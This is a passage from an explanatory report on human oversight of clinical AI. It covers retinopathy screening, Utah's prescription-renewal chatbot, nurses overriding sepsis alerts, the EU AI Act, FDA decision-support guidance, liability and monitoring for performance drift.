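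The system's limited role makes it easier to accept that it misses 13 patients in 100 with no human check. It answers one question about one disease, a false alarm leads to an eye examination, and most missed patients should get another chance at detection within a year. A patient with sudden loss of vision needs a doctor whatever the software reports.

The realistic alternative to an AI test is often no examination at all. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports a trial in which all of the young people offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic had their eyes examined within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. The 100% is expected, since the test took place during the clinic visit, but the gap shows how a system that is less accurate than a specialist could still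 find more disease. If a perfect specialist saw only 22% of patients, she would find 22% of the damaged eyes, while the software, testing everyone, would find 87%.

Utah's prescription pilot also keeps to a narrow task. Its chatbot, made by Doctronic, renews drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. When the pilot began in January 2026, Politico reported that it covered about 190 common medicines and excluded injections and drugs for pain or attention deficit disorder. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the chatbot acted alone in that class.

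Reviewing 250 renewals would catch a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If the doctors found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 12 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. To bring that limit down to one in 1,000, they would have to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a dangerous one. Continued random checks would also show whether the error rate rose later, for example after a change to the model.

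As evidence, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That agreement does not prove the plans were right, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. A renewal usually goes wrong because something has changed since the last prescription, such as the patient's kidney function or another drug. Whether it is safe to renew the man's warfarin could depend on whether he remembers to mention last week's antibiotic.

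Delay is also risky, because a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets. A fair trial of the pilot would count missed doses as well as dangerous renewals, and compare both with what happens when patients wait for a doctor.

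## What makes human oversight of these systems real?

A clinician's veto can prevent an error only if she has time to check the advice, information that doesn't come from the system, the competence to judge what she finds, the authority to refuse, and confidence that nobody will punish her for a justified refusal. If any one of these is missing, the oversight may be only nominal. A skilled pharmacist who has all afternoon to review the antibiotic order for the man on warfarin will still approve it if the warfarin is missing from the only drug list he can see.

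Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that if a system is so opaque that nobody could assess the factors behind its recommendation in a reasonable clinical time, it is replacing the clinician's decision, even if the vendor sells it as decision support. They also describe how an algorithm might clear a patient to go home although he can't walk on level ground and his building has stairs at the entrance and more inside. Someone who reviews only the algorithm's data can't catch this mistake without asking about his home.

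The test is too strict if taken literally, because a clinician can sometimes check a conclusion without understanding how the model reached it. For example, a nurse who finds a patient sitting up and eating lunch has some evidence against a warning of imminent collapse.

### Nurses who disagreed with sepsis alerts

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described a disagreement of this kind in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused.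 A doctor overheard them and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, was sure that a sepsis alert about one of her patients was wrong because it didn't account for his leukaemia. The hospital's rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert, and Beebe needed a doctor's approval to override it, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report.

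| What an overseer needs | Hart | Beebe |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Very little, in an emergency | Not reported |
| Independent information | He saw the catheter | She knew about the leukaemia |
| Competence | Experienced nurse | Experienced cancer nurse |
| Authority to refuse | Disputed until a doctor stepped in | Only with a doctor's approval |
| No penalty for a justified refusal | No penalty reported, but colleagues took it as defiance | Unclear: the report raised the question of discipline for wrong overrides |

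Both nurses had relevant information and the experience to interpret it, but neither had clear authority to act on it. Hart's objection led to a different treatment because a doctor happened to hear it. Beebe's hospital had a formal route, but its rule made the alert somewhat like a hard stop in reverse, since she needed a third party's approval not to act on it.

Hart's case also shows that checking the prediction is not enough. The woman may well have had sepsis, but Hart objected to the fluids, the standard treatment the protocol attached to the alert, because he thought they would hurt her.

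The hospitals also have a reasonable case for requiring a doctor's approval. Sepsis can kill quickly, and people with leukaemia are especially vulnerable to infection, so a nurse who confidently dismisses an alert could be dangerously wrong. A doctor provides a second opinion, as long as they answer promptly. Hart's hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, but that AI "supports, not supersedes" its care teams' judgement.

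Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from other high-risk patients. Even at that rate, the team produces a smaller share of false positives than most of the alert systems described in this report. Kaiser's remote monitoring programme was also associated with fewer deaths, so the policy could still help patients even though it frustrates nurses. Kaiser responded that decisions remain with care teams and that it tests and continuously monitors its systems.

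UC Davis has also turned down a system that its nurses found unhelpful. In 2023 it began a pilot of BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on its bone marrow transplant unit. When nurses raised concerns, hospital leaders had few clear answers, according to Beebe. Nurses heard that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but she pointed out that those vital signs would change late in such a stroke. She found the alerts vague and often found nothing wrong when she followed them up. After about a year, UC Davis decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

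These are individual accounts, and Beebe is also a union representative. They show how oversight can break down but not how often, and nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed Hart's patient.

### How a penalty changes a nurse's decision

Fear of discipline can lead a nurse to follow an alert she should override, even when she is confident that it is wrong. Suppose that following a wrong alert does 10 units of harm to the patient and overriding a correct one does 30. A nurse who considers only the patient should override when she is more than 75% sure that the alert is wrong.

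If she also expects discipline for overriding an alert that turns out to be right, and this matters as much to her as 60 units of harm, she will override only when she is more than 90% sure the alert is wrong. At 85%, she follows the alert, even though this does the patient an average of 8.5 units of harm and overriding it would do 4.5.

A hospital still needs a way to handle careless overrides. It could judge each one by what the nurse knew and checked at the time, rather than by how the patient fared. It could also review alerts that nurses wrongly followed, so that overriding isn't the only choice that can lead to a review.

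### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely.

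The article also mentions automation bias by name. Developers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness is a modest requirement, given that even a 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from this bias.

Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face picked out of a crowd, before anyone acts on it, but the article has no such rule for medical systems.

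Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time to check the output, but neither article sets a minimum time or rules out disciplining staff after a justified override. A hospital might also comply by naming doctors as the overseers, which would leave a nurse in Beebe's position no better off.

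### Which clinical systems the Act covers

Under Article 6, AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product before it goes on sale. The vast majority of AI medical devices, including decision support software, need such an assessment, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that software supplied as an update, an add-on or a remote service can also count. A hospital therefore couldn't avoid the rules just because its language model runs on another company's servers.

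Annex III of the Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

Some systems may fall outside these rules, however. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* reports that most devices in the lowest risk class, and devices that hospitals build for their own use, are not high-risk under the medical device route. A hospital that builds its own sepsis model might therefore avoid requirements that a company selling the same model would have to meet. A simple warfarin rule may not count as AI, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

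The requirements also don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, or *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply to emergency triage and other Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore install a sepsis model in July 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. The exemption may also discourage developers from improving older systems, since a significant change would bring them under the rules.

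The Omnibus weakened a related duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would move medical devices to a different part of the Act. The Omnibus left them where they were, so the Act's requirements will apply to them directly. *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, published by Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess medical devices, confirms this.

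### How the FDA defines independent review

American law first asks whether decision support software is a medical device at all. Congress exempted some of it in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
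| It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Using a single blood glucose result | Tracking hourly pulse and oxygen readings to detect deterioration |
| It works from ordinary medical information | Using a diagnosis in the patient's record | Analysing a CT scan |
| It supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Listing treatment options for pneumonia | Sounding an alarm for sepsis |
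| The professional can independently review the basis for its advice | Showing how the patient matches a guideline and which data are missing | Suggesting follow-up after a mammogram without showing which factors mattered |

Drug interaction warnings can qualify for the exemption, so the warfarin alert could reach doctors without FDA review. But the agency's examples are notifications, and a hard stop fits less easily with the third condition, which excludes software meant to replace or direct a clinician's judgement.

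The FDA treats sepsis alarms as medical devices even when they use only ordinary information from the patient's record. It reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead to errors of both commission and omission. The evidence on time pressure is more mixed than the agency suggests, but its conclusion is sensible because a doctor can't independently review advice she has no time to read.

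The fourth condition concerns how the developer designed and described the software, so it can't guarantee that a review takes place. A tool for choosing blood pressure drugs could meet the condition by explaining its recommendations clearly and linking to the guidelines. If a clinic then gives its doctors 20 seconds per recommendation, the tool still qualifies, but few doctors will read the explanation.

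### What changed in 2026

The FDA's new guidance is more permissive about software that offers only one option. In 2022, the agency said that software was a device if it gave a single specific recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency has removed those statements. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements. The software is still legally a device, so the agency could later decide to enforce them.

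For example, software could recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It could also predict heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but a prediction for the next 24 hours would remain under FDA oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance doesn't specify how far ahead software must predict to fall outside that oversight. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance also doesn't explain how developers should decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

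A list at least reminds the doctor that there are alternatives. If the screen shows a single antibiotic, she has to think of them herself, and the experiments on wording suggest that recommendations influence people more than descriptions do. The FDA's examples rely on a professional to review the output, so the change increases reliance on human review just as the advice becomes more directive. But a list padded with poor options would waste the doctor's time and might lead her to pick one of them.

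The guidance also lets developers describe their methods in less detail and encourages them to put the most relevant information first. This could help doctors, who are more likely to read a short explanation than a long one. Gonzalez and Newberger, who write for a blog on FDA law, welcome some of the changes but question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores may endanger patients if they haven't been properly validated. The FDA issued the revision without first asking for public comment.

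### State laws on who decides

Some US states reserve particular decisions for clinicians. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician has to make that decision. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and required a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates.

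These laws specify who must decide or review, but they don't ensure that the person has time to do it well. An insurer's doctor who approves hundreds of software-drafted denials a day could be the official decision-maker while barely considering each case. None of the three laws was written to protect a hospital nurse who overrides a sepsis alert.

### Who is liable?

Malpractice liability generally depends on whether a clinician met the standard of care, which roughly means doing what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor may therefore be liable for following wrong advice if a competent colleague would have noticed the mistake, or for overriding right advice without a good reason. In the second case, the software's log will record that she saw a warning and dismissed it. In principle, a reasonable decision that turns out badly is not negligent, but the people who judge whether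 it was reasonable already know that the patient was harmed.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors might judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice before a patient came to harm. The study surveyed 2,000 American adults. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted its advice faced a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. Participants read written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. Still, the results suggest that doctors can have a legal incentive to accept the AI's advice.

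The hospital may share responsibility because it chooses the system, sets the alert thresholds and decides how many patients each clinician sees. The developer may be responsible for a faulty product or misleading claims about its accuracy, but it can argue that the clinician had the final say. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. Injured patients won't have to prove that the developer was negligent, but they will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm.

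*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) warns that human oversight could mainly serve to identify someone to blame. It imagines a clinic that introduces a highly accurate system, asks its physicians only to approve or flag the output, and gives them more patients because reviewing takes less time. The physicians have to decide so quickly that most accept the system's advice. If the advice is wrong, they may still be held responsible for a failure that the clinic's schedule made likely. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone who absorbs blame in this way when it belongs partly to the hospital or developer.

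Suppose a physician has to approve 50 recommendations a day, a proper check takes ten minutes, and the clinic allows four hours for the task. She can check 24 of them properly, and she signs the other 26 without a proper check. Even if she makes no mistakes in her checks, she will approve about half of the system's errors.

Someone has to answer to the patient. A harmed patient shouldn't have to work out whether the cause was the training data, an alert threshold or a tired doctor before anyone explains what happened. The treating clinician knows the case and can apologise, correct the treatment and learn from the mistake. If she could always blame the software, she would have less reason to check it.

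This is a good argument for having a named clinician explain the decision, but a weaker one for making her bear most of the cost. The hospital could compensate the patient, then seek a contribution from the developer if the software was faulty. The clinician would remain liable for her own carelessness, such as approving a recommendation without looking at it when she had time to check. This would also give the hospital a financial reason to provide that time. Giorgetti and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how courts should divide liability.

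### What a hospital can monitor

Most hospitals can already count overrides and record clinicians' reasons for them, which helps identify bad alerts. At one hospital described earlier, a single rule about anticoagulants produced almost half of the "very severe" interaction alerts. The reasons are less reliable, because clinicians who promised to monitor a patient often left no evidence that they did. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the reasons against patients' records.

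There is better evidence for tracking what happens to patients after overrides. All five studies of this question in Poly and colleagues' review found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides, so those overrides are a warning sign. An audit should also include accepted advice, or it will miss commission errors. However, these studies don't show that hospitals with such audits have fewer injuries.

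Feedback to individual clinicians can change their behaviour. At Penda Health, the share of visits "left in red", meaning that they ended with a red alert unresolved, fell after managers began showing clinical officers their own rates. But a manager who treats every unresolved alert as a failure will discourage justified refusals. It would be safer to have colleagues review a sample of overrides and tell each clinician which ones were sound.

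Hospitals also need to watch for performance drift, a change in accuracy after installation. The number of alerts can be misleading. Suppose a model detects 80% of patients with a condition and correctly clears 90% of the others. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the condition, the model raises 170 alerts, of which 47% are right. If only 50 have it, the model raises 135, of which 30% are right. The hospital would see fewer alerts and might conclude that the system had improved, although a larger share would be false.

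A model's accuracy can drift when the patients it is used on change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, because the pandemic had changed its patients so much that the model was raising spurious alerts. Regular accuracy checks can detect this drift, but if an alert prompts treatment that prevents a patient from deteriorating, it may later look like a false alarm. To avoid this, a hospital could have doctors judge a random sample of alerts from what was known at the time.

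Michigan's decision and the BioButton pilot show that hospitals can withdraw a system, but no trial has compared different procedures for doing so. A workable plan would name someone with the authority to switch the system off at any hour, set the level of accuracy or harm that triggers a review, and specify how staff will work without the system. The hospital should rehearse working without it, because nurses who have come to rely on a deterioration alert may need to make extra checks on their patients as soon as it stops.
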